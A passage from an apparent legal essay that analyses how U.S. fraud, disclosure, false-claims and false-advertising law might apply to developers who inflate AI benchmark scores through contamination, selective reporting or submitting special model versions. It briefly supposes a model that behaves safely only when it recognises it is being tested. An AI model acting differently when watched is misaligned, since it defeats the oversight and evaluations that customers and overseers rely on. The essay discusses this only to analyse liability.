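In Norcia's case the product allegedly cheated on other people's benchmarks, but buyers of Intel's Pentium 4 processor had alleged in an earlier lawsuit that Intel tampered with the benchmarks themselves. According to the court's account in *Janet Skold, et al. vs. Intel Corporation*, the buyers said that after the Pentium 4 scored badly on performance tests, Intel secretly wrote two new ones that suited it better, WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001. Intel then allegedly released them through the Business Applications Performance Corporation (BAPCo), which appeared to be independent.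 Hewlett-Packard (HP), which sold computers containing the chip, allegedly helped to hide this and quoted the scores in its marketing. The buyers also accused Intel of disabling features on its older Pentium III to make the new chip look better, according to *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, a page by their law firm, Gibbs Mura.

Intel failed to get the case dismissed in May 2014 and settled the day before the trial was due to start. It agreed to pay $15 to each buyer who made a valid claim and to donate $4 million in money or computer products to non-profit organisations. The Register's *FIFTEEN whole dollars on offer for cranky Pentium 4 buyers* reported that Intel and HP never admitted liability and maintained that the benchmarks were entirely fair. Neither this settlement nor Samsung's established whether the company had broken the law.

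Laptop buyers made a similar accusation about MobileMark 2007, a BAPCo benchmark for battery life. In the Northern District of California's *In re Intel Laptop Battery Litigation*, they produced internal documents to support their claim that Intel wrote benchmarks and donated them to BAPCo to make them look neutral. An HP employee stated that many companies had written the benchmark together. Judge James Ware ruled in December 2010 that this was a genuine dispute for trial, but he dismissed all three named buyers because they had no standing to sue. One had bought the laptop with his company's money, and another's mother had paid for hers. Bricketto (2011) reported in *Intel Dodges Class Action Over Benchmark Practices* that in April 2011 Intel won dismissal of what appears to be the same case.

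The Intel buyers had an advantage over Norcia because they accused Intel of making a false statement itself, that the benchmarks were independent. That would mislead buyers even if every score were accurate. AI developers also write benchmarks, which isn't deceptive if they disclose it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. A developer would come much closer to what the Intel buyers alleged if it described a benchmark as independent but had secretly paid for it or seen its questions in advance.

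### When silence is actionable

A seller generally does not have to volunteer everything that might put a buyer off. The easiest exception to justify is the half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. "An independent laboratory measured 85%" is a half-truth if the laboratory tested a version that customers cannot buy. Norcia could not use this exception because Samsung had said nothing about benchmarks.

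The Ninth Circuit's *In re Plum Baby Food Litigation* (2025) explains when California's consumer protection statutes require a company to speak. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court that covers California. A company may have to disclose a defect that creates an unreasonable safety hazard. Otherwise the defect must be both material and central to the product's function, and one of four further conditions must hold:

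- the company owes the buyer a special duty of loyalty, as a trustee would;
- the company alone knows the fact, and the buyer could not reasonably find it out;
- the company actively conceals the fact;
- the company has told a half-truth.

The buyers in that case complained that Plum's labels did not mention that its baby food might contain heavy metals. They lost partly because several public sources had reported the metals and Plum had acknowledged them on its website. The court also held that active concealment requires some act of hiding or covering up, not just silence. An AI developer that altered its records to hide benchmark contamination would have done more than stay silent.

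Courts disagree about which defects are central to a product. In *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* (2018), Judge Donato wrote that "no reasonable person could disagree" that speed and performance are central to a smartphone. But in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that security flaws in Intel's processors were not central. Buyers might well care about security, but the chips had never stopped computing, and no attacker had exploited the flaws. The same court had ruled earlier, in *Hodsdon v. Mars, Inc.* (2018), that a chocolate maker did not have to disclose possible child labour in its supply chain, because such labour did not affect the chocolate.

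Under these rulings, AI developers might have a clearer duty to disclose that a model's coding score is inflated than that its safety score is. An inflated coding score resembles the phone's speed, so a developer that knew of the problem might have to disclose it. A model that behaves safely only when it recognises a test (case 5) resembles the flawed processors, since it still answers questions and writes code. Its buyers would probably have to argue that it was an unreasonable safety hazard, and the Ninth Circuit requires more than "conjectural and hypothetical" injuries for that.

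The law is unsettled even within California. Some federal judges used to think that companies had to disclose only safety problems, until a state appeals court rejected that reading in 2015. State appeals courts have also disagreed about whether the four conditions apply to these statutes, and the California Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to settle the standard. The baby food and processor rulings are not binding precedents.

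The condition that only the company knows the fact will probably cause the most argument in contamination cases, because so much criticism of benchmarks is public. Donato discussed a laptop buyer who had complained about an advertised battery life of "up to 3.32 hours". That figure came from MobileMark 2007, which allegedly tested the laptop with a dim screen, no wireless connection and its processor at 5–7.5% of normal capacity. The buyer lost on this point because *Newsweek* had criticised the test for the same reasons more than nine months before the purchase. Toyota had won on similar grounds over the Prius's fuel economy, which *Consumer Reports* had already found to be worse than the official estimate.

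A developer in case 2, which knows that its training data contained the questions, would argue that buyers had the same kind of warning. But *Newsweek* had described the exact test conditions that the laptop buyer complained about, while an article explaining that benchmark questions often leak does not tell anyone that a particular developer trained on them. The developer's argument is much stronger once someone has tested its model and published the result, as OpenAI did for three models on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who bought one of those models a year before publication could still argue that only its developer knew.

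A developer may also learn about a problem after it has published a score. Section 551 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that courts often follow, addresses this situation. If a party to a business deal says something true, or believed to be true, and later learns that it is false or misleading, that party must take reasonable care to correct it before the deal is complete. Suppose a developer honestly announces a score of 85% in March, and in May its engineers find the benchmark's questions in the training data, which moves the developer from case 1 to case 2. A customer who relied on the score and signed a contract in June could base a claim on the developer's silence, while one who signed in April would need another theory, such as breach of warranty. Monthly subscriptions are harder to classify, because a subscriber could argue that each renewal is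 a new deal.

### A special version on a leaderboard

A developer that quotes a leaderboard rank in its launch post is making the claim itself, even if someone else calculated the number. The FTC had originally given Barclay its 1 mg rating, but Brown & Williamson was still liable for continuing to advertise it. Naming the leaderboard as the source does little to help in case 4, because readers will still assume that the model on sale earned the rank. The outcome is less clear if an employee merely shares a link to the leaderboard. A court would probably ask whether the company was presenting the rank as a reason to buy.

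A developer that submits a special version and says nothing in public looks more like Samsung, but its position is worse in one respect. Samsung allegedly rigged phones that reviewers tested for themselves. A developer that submits a model under the name of its commercial product tells the leaderboard's operator that the two are the same. If that is untrue and the operator publishes the name with a score, the operator is repeating the developer's false statement. In Norcia, there was no original false statement to repeat. The developer also chose which version to enter, and some developers on Chatbot Arena could choose which private results to leave unpublished. These choices would help a customer argue that the developer participated in the deception and controlled it.

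The customer would still need a record of what they had read. Norcia also complained that Samsung advertised 16 gigabytes of storage when pre-installed software took up about half of it. Samsung had made that statement, but Norcia had seen the figure only on other websites. Donato dismissed the claim partly because Norcia did not identify what he had read, when he had read it or which of Samsung's statements it came from. Leaderboard ranks can change daily, so a customer who kept no copy could have the same problem.

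Small print could help or hurt the developer, depending on where it appears and how much it explains. Plum's website helped defeat the claim that only Plum knew about the metals, but Samsung's public code did not help Samsung, because few buyers could have understood it. A plain sentence on the product page is more like Plum's website, while a line in the appendix of a long technical report is closer to Samsung's code. A customer could call Meta's "experimental" label for its Llama 4 arena entry a half-truth, because it left out that Meta had customised the model to please voters. Meta would reply that anyone who read the word knew enough to ask about the model.

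### What evaluators owe their readers

A customer might also sue the organisation that published the score. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), a California Court of Appeal case, a woman bought shoes bearing the seal of *Good Housekeeping* magazine and slipped and hurt herself the same day. Hearst, the magazine's publisher, had been paid to advertise the shoes and to let them carry its seal, and it told readers that it satisfied itself that advertised products were "good ones". She alleged that Hearst had either not tested the shoes or tested them carelessly.

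The court allowed her to sue for *negligent misrepresentation*, which means making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. Hearst had used its reputation to promote the shoes for its own profit, so it owed ordinary care to people who trusted the seal. It could not defend the phrase "good ones" as mere opinion, because it had presented itself as a disinterested expert. But the court refused to hold Hearst to a warranty, reasoning that someone who examines samples should not be liable for every defective pair. Publishers that only carry advertisements are less exposed to liability, and in *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987) the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of a claim against one.

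A patient injured by a medical model might use this precedent against an evaluator that took the developer's money and carelessly certified the model as safe, but a company that only overpaid for a weak coding assistant could not. In *Leining v. Foster Poultry Farms, Inc.* (2021), a shopper had paid extra for chicken that the American Humane Association had certified as humanely raised, and she said the certification meant nothing. The California Court of Appeal rejected her claim of careless certification because she had suffered no physical injury.

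Customers who have lost only money must rely on section 552 of the Restatement. It applies to someone who, in the course of business, carelessly supplies false information to guide others in their business transactions. The main limit, quoted in *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*, is that only a "limited group" of people can recover, those the supplier means to guide or knows its client means to guide.

The California Supreme Court's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992) shows how much this limit excludes. The accounting firm Arthur Young had approved the 1982 accounts of Osborne Computer, which then went bankrupt. An expert for the investors found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit, and a jury awarded the investors about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The court overturned the award because only Osborne, as the client, could sue for professional negligence. Others could recover for negligent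 misrepresentation, but only if the auditor had intended its report to influence a particular transaction, or type of transaction, with people like them. The fact that the auditor could foresee investors reading the report was not enough.

This rule probably protects the operator of a public leaderboard well, since anyone can read the leaderboard and use it for any purpose. An evaluator is much more exposed if a developer hires it to test a model and it knows the report will go to a particular bank that is deciding whether to buy. The rule protects only against claims of carelessness. The court held that an auditor who commits intentional fraud can be liable to any reader it should reasonably have foreseen, so a leaderboard operator that knowingly published a special version's score as the product's would lose that protection. Section 552 also imposes wider liability on anyone with a public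 duty to supply information, extending it to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. If a statute required evaluators to report on AI models for customers' benefit, a careless evaluator might be liable to all of those customers.

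## Fraud, the developer's knowledge and the buyer's reliance

Customers who feel cheated by a benchmark score will usually want to sue the developer rather than an evaluator. Fraud is the most serious accusation they can make and one of the hardest to prove. The FTC won against Brown & Williamson by showing how the public would read an advertisement, but a customer alleging fraud must show what the developer knew and what the customer believed.

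Lawyers call the civil claim *deceit*. A claimant has to prove five things:

- the defendant made a false statement of material fact;
- it knew that the statement was false, or was reckless about whether it was true;
- it intended the claimant to act on the statement;
- the claimant did act on it, and was justified in doing so;
- the claimant lost money as a result.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), Justice Barrett explained that a claim in deceit requires an economic loss, although some other kinds of fraud do not. This requirement rules out some buyers who have good reason to be angry. For example, a bank that paid a fair price for a model that works well has no claim in deceit, even if the developer lied about the model's benchmark score. The bank may be able to cancel the contract, which most courts have historically allowed without proof of loss.

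A developer that puts a score in a launch announcement intends customers to act on it. Reliance and loss depend mostly on the buyer. The first two requirements therefore distinguish the cases.

| Case | Is the statement false? | Did the developer know? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contaminated, developer unaware | Only if buyers take the score as a guide to unseen questions | No, so deceit fails |
| 2. Contaminated, developer aware | As in case 1, but easier to attack as a half-truth | Yes |
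| 3. Best of many private versions | Only as a half-truth, and the gain may be too small to be material | It knew of the selection, but may have thought it harmless |
| 4. Different version on sale | Yes | Almost always |

Case 2 depends on the rule about half-truths. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), Justice Thomas gave the example of a job applicant's CV that might be true in every word but lists earlier jobs and then "retirement", without mentioning that the retirement was a prison sentence for a $12 million bank fraud. The Court rejected the defendant's argument that a partial disclosure misleads only if it includes something unfavourable. That helps claimants in AI cases, because a table of benchmark scores normally contains only favourable results.

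Case 3 is weaker. The developer knew that it had tested ten versions, but fraud requires it to have known that publishing the best result would mislead. If rivals do the same, its staff may honestly have thought that readers allowed for this practice. In case 4, somebody chose which version to submit and which to sell, so the developer's best defence on knowledge is that it mixed them up.

### How much the developer has to know

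The classic ruling on the state of mind required for fraud is the House of Lords' *Derry v Peek* (1889), which also influenced American law. A tramway company's prospectus said that it had the right to run its trams by steam, although it still needed consent from the Board of Trade, a government department. The directors had assumed consent was a formality, but the Board refused it for most of the line. The Lords held that the directors had not committed fraud, because they honestly believed the statement. A false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. An unreasonable belief is not fraud in itself, though a very unreasonable one suggests that the speaker did not really hold it.

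The Restatement (Second) of Torts adds that people commit fraud if they claim to have a basis for a statement when they know they do not. A developer would do this, for example, if it wrote that it had checked its training data for benchmark questions and removed them, knowing that nobody had checked. If the questions were there, the developer could not defend itself by saying that it had hoped they were not.

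In its announcement about SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended protecting published test sets with passwords and filtering training data strictly for *canary strings*, which are distinctive character sequences that benchmark authors add so that developers can find and exclude the test. A developer that forgot to run the filter was careless, which is not enough for deceit. If the filter found benchmark questions and managers told the engineers to stop looking, the developer was at least reckless, and a court would probably treat it much like the developer in case 2.

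### What a company knows when its teams know different things

To decide what a company knew, a court has to look at what particular people in it knew. The engineers who assembled the training data may know that it contained the benchmark questions, while the staff who wrote the launch announcement do not. Whether the developer "knew" then depends on whether the law lets the court combine what the two groups knew.

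Courts have mostly refused to combine what different employees knew when a statute requires a guilty state of mind. In the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the government accused a contractor of submitting false claims for payment, and the trial judge told the jury it could combine employees' knowledge. The appeals court rejected the instruction because it let the government prove knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", as quoted in Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). According to Gibson Dunn (2011), the contractor escaped a $6.49 million verdict and got a new trial. But in an earlier case, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), another federal appeals court allowed a jury to add up employees' knowledge when a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals.

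Even if individual employees knew the whole truth about a product, that may not be enough to show that the company knew it. *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) was a securities case about a surgical gown that had failed quality tests. In the opinion published by FindLaw, the judges accepted that a handful of employees knew about the problems and had raised the alarm internally. But the investor's complaint offered "no connective tissue between those employees and the alleged misstatements", as quoted in Proskauer's *Corporate scienter requires link between employees with knowledge and the alleged misstatements*. It did not say what part they had played in writing or reviewing the company's public statements. The court allowed for exceptional cases in which a fact is "so dramatic" that the company must have known it, but Paul, Weiss' *Second Circuit significantly increases the burden of pleading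 corporate scienter* reports that failures in a "key product" did not qualify.

AI developers will find this defence harder to use than a large manufacturer would. The researchers who run the benchmarks often help write the document that reports the results, which supplies the connection missing in *Jackson*. The defence is stronger if only the data team knew about the contamination and nobody showed that team the announcement. A claimant would therefore want the announcement's review history as much as the training data.

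A developer that has publicly called a benchmark contaminated will find it difficult to plead ignorance. OpenAI did so with SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop reporting the score too. Suppose another developer makes a similar announcement about its own models on its research blog, while its sales page still advertises 81% on the same benchmark. The announcement is in the company's name, and its marketing staff could have read it. If they kept the number anyway, a jury could infer that they knew or did not care. The developer could answer that it admitted only to some contamination, and that nobody knows whether the correct score is 80% or 60%. It could also argue that a company trying to deceive its customers would hardly have published the problem. The announcement would also help it on reliance, because customers could have read it too.

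A company whose model a rival has audited has notice of an accusation, but it may honestly believe the accusation is wrong. The longer it kept advertising the score without investigating, the worse that would look.

Yann LeCun's comment that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" is less useful as evidence than a company announcement because it is an employee's remark. But LeCun was a senior insider, and the practice he described fits what outsiders had already found. The Decoder also quotes him as saying that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "was really upset" and lost confidence in everyone involved. A chief executive seems unlikely to react so strongly to a harmless difference in test settings.

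But Zuckerberg's reaction also suggests that he had not known beforehand, which would help Meta if a claimant accused its top management of fraud. LeCun did not say which scores were wrong, by how much or who was responsible. He was at a distance from the language-model team, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him. He also had a commercial interest, because his new company is building an alternative to the kind of model he was criticising.

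The federal rules of evidence also make LeCun's remark harder to use against Meta. An employee's statement generally counts against the employer only if the employee made it while still employed and about a matter within the scope of the job. Meta could dispute both points, and a claimant would probably have to call LeCun as a witness. The remark would be most useful at the start of a lawsuit, when it would help justify a demand for records of which version Meta ran on which benchmark. It would not prove much at trial without those records.

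### What the buyer relied on

Deceit requires *justifiable* reliance, which is easier to prove than reasonable reliance. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Field v. Mans* (1995) with examples from the Restatement. A land buyer can recover if the seller falsely said there was no mortgage, even if the buyer could have discovered it by crossing the street to the public registry, but someone who buys a one-eyed horse described as sound cannot recover if he saw the horse first. Benchmark contamination is much less obvious than a missing eye, and most buyers of AI models have no public record they can check for it.

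A buyer that ran its own trial will find it harder to prove reliance. Under the Restatement, a seller is not liable if the buyer's decision resulted from the buyer's own investigation. A bank that tried a model on its own code for three months may well have bought it because of the trial. The bank could reply that it had shortlisted three models by their published scores and would not otherwise have tried this one. That would show that the score influenced the purchase, but the bank would still have known from the trial roughly what it was buying, so it would have difficulty proving a loss.

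A buyer's investigation does not protect a seller that interfered with it. If the developer supplied its special version for the bank's trial and its ordinary version afterwards, the bank's claim is about as strong as if it had run no trial.

Many customers never open a *model card*, the document in which a developer describes a model and its test results. If the score appeared only there, a customer who neither read the card nor heard about the score from someone who had did not rely on the score. In advertising generally, it is more common for the number to appear in the advertisement and the qualification in the technical document. A customer who trusted the advertisement can argue that fraud law does not require buyers to look for a contradiction. A court would probably be less sympathetic to a large company that had signed a contract with the model card attached.

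Developers can also argue that nobody should trust benchmark scores any more. Researchers and journalists have reported so much gaming that a professional buyer who takes a score at face value is arguably ignoring an obvious defect. Some courts, particularly in New York, expect sophisticated buyers to investigate when they have reason to suspect a problem.

A buyer's lawyer would reply that this argument would let a developer lie freely once enough of its competitors had done so. A general suspicion that sellers exaggerate is not knowledge that this seller has lied. Developers also keep asking buyers to trust them. For example, when Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets, he gave customers a reason to disregard the rumours that it had.

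As with the duty to disclose, a specific report helps the developer far more than general criticism does. If a company chose Maverick for its arena rating after LMArena had listed the standard version in 32nd place, it would struggle to argue that it justifiably relied on the second-place ranking.

### When the developer was only careless

A developer in case 1 has a complete defence to deceit, so its customers may sue for negligent misrepresentation instead, as the injured shopper did against *Good Housekeeping*'s publisher. They would have to show that a competent developer would have found the contamination, and to do so they could compare the developer's conduct with OpenAI's advice on filtering.

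However, sellers do not usually owe this duty to every buyer. In *Kimmell v. Schaefer* (1996), New York's highest court required a special relationship and considered whether the speaker had special expertise, whether the listener had particular reason to trust the speaker, and whether the speaker knew what the information was for. A subscriber who saw an advertisement will rarely meet that test. A hospital might meet it if the developer's specialists studied its records system and wrote a report predicting how the model would perform there. Courts in many states also tell buyers who have lost only money to sue under their contract instead.

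Under the Restatement, buyers who were negligent in relying on a statement cannot recover for negligent misrepresentation. Published warnings about benchmarks would therefore count against them more heavily than in a claim for deceit.

### Theranos and the difference between investors and patients

Fraud can also be a crime. The closest criminal analogy to a gamed benchmark case involves Theranos, a company that claimed to run accurate blood tests on a drop from a finger. In *United States of America v. Elizabeth A. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the wire fraud convictions of the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and its president, Ramesh Balwani. *Wire fraud* is the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception.

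Several of the methods described at the trials resemble ways of gaming a benchmark. Theranos invited important guests, including investors, to watch its device test their blood, but the device ran a "null protocol" while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines. A former laboratory director testified that the company also used other manufacturers' machines for its proficiency tests, which regulators require as a neutral check on quality, but ran patients' samples on its own device. This very closely resembles case 4. Holmes also put drug companies' logos on favourable reports about the technology, although the companies had neither validated it nor authorised the use of their logos.

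Theranos employees testified that the device kept failing quality checks and that they had told Holmes and Balwani at the time, so the prosecutors did not need to combine what different teams knew. AI researchers who send similar warnings to their managers could be equally important witnesses. The Ninth Circuit held, however, that some of the laboratory directors' explanations of why the results were unreliable were expert opinion, which is subject to stricter rules. By the same reasoning, a former engineer could describe finding benchmark questions in the training data, but might have to qualify as an expert before telling a jury how those questions affected the score.

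Holmes's jury convicted her on four counts involving investors, failed to agree on three others and acquitted her on all four counts involving patients. One juror told ABC News, in an interview carried by ABC7 Chicago, that Holmes was "one step removed" from the patients but had "final approval" of what investors received. Another juror gave much the same explanation in San Jose Inside's *What It Was Like on Elizabeth Holmes Jury for 18 Weeks*. The jurors did not decide that patients had no legal protection. A different jury convicted Balwani on every count, including those involving patients, after hearing evidence that linked him to inaccurate results and to the purchase of advertisements. Balwani was sentenced to almost 13 years in prison and Holmes to just over 11. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's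 Conviction Challenge*.

The split suggests that an AI developer's chief executive runs a greater criminal risk if they personally present an inflated score to investors than if the marketing department prints it in an advertisement. The marketing department's managers would have little reason to feel reassured by that. Sincere enthusiasm is also a limited defence. The juror who spoke to ABC News said that the jury respected Holmes's belief in her technology, but it still convicted her for what she had told investors.

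### Lies that leave the buyer no poorer

Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone lost money, although Theranos's investors lost hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Kousisis*, a painting company won work on two Philadelphia landmarks by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed invoices along for a small fee. The company made a gross profit of more than $20 million. The painting was satisfactory, and the company argued that the state had received what it paid for.

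The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Someone who uses a material lie to persuade a customer to hand over money commits wire fraud, even if the customer gets something of equal value. Justice Barrett cited an 1840 Maine case in which a seller passed off a different horse as one called "the Charley". The seller insisted that the horse was just as good, but the court upheld his conviction.

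A developer in case 4 could therefore face prosecution even if the model was worth what the customer paid. The customer's satisfaction would defeat a claim in deceit but not a criminal charge. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended to defraud, which excludes case 1, and that obtaining money or property was an aim of the scheme. A researcher who inflated a score only to impress colleagues would not meet the second condition.

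Materiality is the main limit, and the Court left its exact meaning open. The defendants proposed the traditional test, under which a lie is material if a reasonable person would consider it important or the speaker knew that this customer would. The government proposed a narrower test, under which the lie must go to the "very essence" of the bargain. Selective reporting that adds two or three points to a score might satisfy the traditional test if the customer was choosing between close rivals. It probably would not satisfy the narrower one, because the customer was paying for a model that could write code and the score was only evidence of that ability. Variant substitution fits either test more easily, because the customer receives a different model from the one whose performance was promised.

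### A minimum score in a government tender

Government customers have a further remedy in the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after contractors cheated the Union army. The Act now imposes triple damages, plus a penalty for each claim, on anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. Private people can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, which gives a developer's own engineers a reason to report false claims.

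The Act makes knowledge somewhat easier to prove than deceit does. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the government need not prove a specific intent to defraud. Materiality is harder to prove. *Escobar* concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic where few of the staff had the right licences. The clinic had billed Medicaid, a public health programme, using codes for particular kinds of therapy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that such bills could be misleading half-truths, but only if the missing fact was material to the government's decision to pay, a standard it called "demanding".

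Suppose a federal agency wants a model to repair its software, and its tender excludes any model that scores below 84% on benchmark X. A developer reports 85% and wins a one-year contract for $6 million, which it bills in 12 monthly invoices.

In case 4, the model the agency receives scores only 78%. Each invoice names the model but omits that a different version met the requirement. The 84% minimum helps to show that this omission was material, but it is not conclusive, because the government cannot make a term material just by labelling it a condition of payment. The agency's conduct is better evidence. If it rejected another bidder for scoring 83%, the developer can hardly argue that the minimum was a formality. If officials discovered the substitution in March and kept paying in full until December, that would be very strong evidence that they did not care about it.

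Case 3 depends on where the agency set the minimum. In the earlier example, ten equally good versions each have an 82.4% chance of answering any of 500 questions correctly. If the minimum is 84%, a single version has about a 19% chance of reaching it, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 88%. Selection makes a pass likely, so a difference of less than two points decides who gets the contract. With a minimum of 75%, the same selection would have made no difference to the result, and the agency would have little to complain about.

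In case 2 the developer can say that the tender asked for a score of 84% and that its model achieved it. Thomas's opinion in *Escobar* offers a good answer: if the government orders guns without specifying that they must shoot, a supplier who knows that it routinely cancels contracts for guns that do not shoot cannot use the omission as a defense. Likewise, an agency may not need to write "on questions the model has not seen" into its tender if the developer knows that the minimum score is meant to measure performance on such questions. The developer would argue that the agency knew about contamination from published reports and paid anyway. But officials would have learned from those reports only that benchmarks leak in general, and *Escobar* gives weight to payments made with actual knowledge that the requirement was violated.

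Case 1 fails for lack of knowledge unless the developer had deliberately avoided checking. Some minimum scores would not matter in any of the cases. The government's lawyers told the Court that a health contractor whose contract required American staplers would be liable for failing to disclose that it used foreign ones. The Court refused to read the Act so broadly. A minimum mathematics score might be just as unimportant in a contract for translating letters.

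If the agency in case 4 proved a loss of $1 million, the developer would owe $3 million in damages. The Act also sets a basic penalty of up to $10,000 per claim, which rises with inflation, so 12 invoices could add as much as $120,000. If the developer had billed daily for a year, the penalties alone could reach $3.65 million.

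## Advertising that says tests prove a claim

A developer that loses sales because of a competitor's inflated benchmark score has an easier case than a deceived customer. It can sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act without proving that anyone lied. If the advertisement claims or implies that tests prove the product superior, the developer only has to show that the tests do not support the claim, not that its own product is as good.

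### What a competitor has to prove

The Ninth Circuit's *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed Co* (1997), a dispute between sellers of lawn grass, lists five elements:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement about its own or another's product;
- the statement deceived a substantial part of its audience, or tended to;
- the deception was material;
- the defendant put the statement into interstate commerce;
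- the claimant lost sales or goodwill as a result, or probably will.

None of these concerns what the defendant knew, so the developer in case 1 cannot defend itself by saying it didn't know its training data contained the questions. Knowledge can still make the developer's position worse. The Ninth Circuit presumes that customers believed and relied on a deliberately false comparison, reasoning that a company that spent heavily trying to deceive people should have to show that the attempt failed.

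A successful claimant can recover the defendant's profits as well as its own losses, and it can get an injunction without proving any loss. Since 2020, the Lanham Act has required courts to presume, unless the defendant shows otherwise, that a claimant who is likely to win will suffer irreparable harm before trial. This makes it easier to stop an advertisement early, which may be worth more than damages when a model is new for only a few months.

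The claimant does not have to be a direct competitor. Static Control made chips for companies that refurbished Lexmark's printer cartridges, and Lexmark had allegedly told those companies that using the chips was illegal. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Static Control to sue because it alleged that Lexmark's statements had reduced its sales and damaged its reputation. By the same reasoning, a start-up whose coding assistant runs on Model B might be able to sue over a launch chart that makes Model B look bad, if it can trace lost customers to the chart.

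According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in 2026 in *Vericool World v. Igloo Products* that a company is not liable to a rival for falsely claiming to be first to market, because the claim does not misrepresent the product's nature, characteristics or qualities. A developer that falsely advertises "the first model to pass 90% on benchmark X" might therefore escape liability for the word "first" but could still be liable for a false score.

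The other ruling, from the Sixth Circuit, concerned two companies that each claimed to be the first African American-owned company to distil bourbon. One had opened its own distillery in 2020, and the other had used someone else's two years earlier. In *CA6 interprets literal falsity narrowly but says materiality implements the standing requirement*, the law professor Tushnet (2026) reports that the company with its own distillery sued and lost because it showed neither an unambiguously false statement nor evidence of deception. AI advertising is often ambiguous in the same way. "Solves 85% of tasks" could mean on the first attempt or within five, and a rival would probably need a survey to prove how buyers understood it.

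### Two ways to defeat "tests prove"

Lawyers call an advertising claim that tests or studies prove something an *establishment claim*. A leading case is *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation* (1992), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. A television commercial said that "tests prove" Quaker State's motor oil protected engines at start-up better than any other leading brand. In those tests, run in 1991, the maker of one of the oil's additives timed how long five oils took to reach the parts of a very cold engine. Quaker State's oil took 345 seconds, and the others took 430 to 510.

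But the commercial was about wear, and the 1991 tests measured only speed. The additive maker had measured wear in 1987, by checking the oil for metal debris. Quaker State's oil reached some parts as much as 100 seconds sooner than a generic competitor, but after 64 starts the amount of debris did not differ significantly. The technicians suspected that oil left over from earlier runs was protecting the engine, so they burned it off between starts, but they still found no significant difference. Castrol's experts testified that the new oil's speed is irrelevant because leftover oil protects the engine until the new oil arrives. The trial judge believed them, and the Second Circuit upheld an order taking the commercial off the air.

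The court explained that what a claimant must prove depends on the wording of the advertisement. If Quaker State had claimed only that its oil protected better, Castrol would have had to prove that Quaker State's oil was no better than its own. Because the commercial relied on tests, Castrol could win by showing either that the tests were too unreliable to establish the claim "with reasonable certainty" or that, even if reliable, they did not prove it. Castrol showed the second, so the court did not need to decide whether the tests were reliable.

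An ad can claim that tests prove something without using the words "tests prove". In *Southland Sod*, the sellers of a grass called Bonsai printed "PROOF THAT BONSAI DWARF GROWTH HABIT SAVES TIME AND MONEY" above a bar chart of clippings from several varieties. They had planted the grass the previous autumn and collected the clippings between March and May. Young Bonsai starts its spring growth about a month later than similar grasses, and rivals said that mature Bonsai had no such advantage.

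The trial judge ruled for the sellers because the chart gave the dates. The Ninth Circuit reversed because a jury could read the heading as a claim about mature grass all year, which one spring's growth did not prove. It also held that "Less is More" was puffery but "50% Less Mowing" was specific enough to sue over.

A developer that advertises only a score gives rivals much less to challenge. If it says just that its model scored 85% on benchmark X, that test result proves the statement. If it puts "best coding model" above a chart that includes rivals' scores, those rivals can argue that the benchmark doesn't prove the heading.

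### A launch chart with unequal settings

Suppose a launch chart headed "Tests prove Model A fixes more bugs than Model B" shows A at 85% and B at 80% on the same 500 tasks. A had five attempts at each task and got credit if any of them worked, while B had one. Suppose also that A always solves 350 of the tasks, never solves 50, and has a 25% chance per attempt of solving each of the other 100. With one attempt per task, A would solve 375 on average, or 75%, which is below B's score. With five, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.75^5) of solving each of those 100 tasks, so it solves about 426 on average, or 85%.

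B's developer could argue that a comparison made this way is too unreliable to prove which model fixes more bugs. The developer would not have to prove that B is better, although rerunning A with one attempt would make its case much stronger.

Equal settings may not be enough if the lead is small. When two models score 85% and 84% on 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if their errors are independent, so a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. The Supreme Court held in *Matrixx* that materiality does not require statistical significance, but significance matters more when the advertiser has claimed proof. The lack of a significant difference in wear was part of the evidence against Quaker State.

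The second route suits a chart that compares models with different tools. Suppose a chart headed "Tests prove Model A knows more medicine" reports that A scored 88% on a set of medical questions with web search and B scored 79% without it. B's developer could win without disputing either score, because even if the results are repeatable, they show only that a model with web search beats one without it.

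A's developer would have a better defence if the chart's heading had been "Model A answers more medical questions correctly" and B were sold without search, because the chart would then compare the products as customers receive them. This defence would be much weaker if B's customers could switch search on.

The fairness of prompts is harder to judge. A developer may spend weeks refining the prompt for its own model and give every rival a generic one, but using the same prompt for all of them can also be unfair, because models respond differently to the same wording. A rival's best evidence would be that its model scores markedly higher than the chart shows when used according to the rival's own published instructions.

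Both routes also apply to the five cases. In cases 1 and 2, the rival can argue that contamination made the test unreliable. In case 4, a test of one version does not prove a claim about another, even if the test is reliable.

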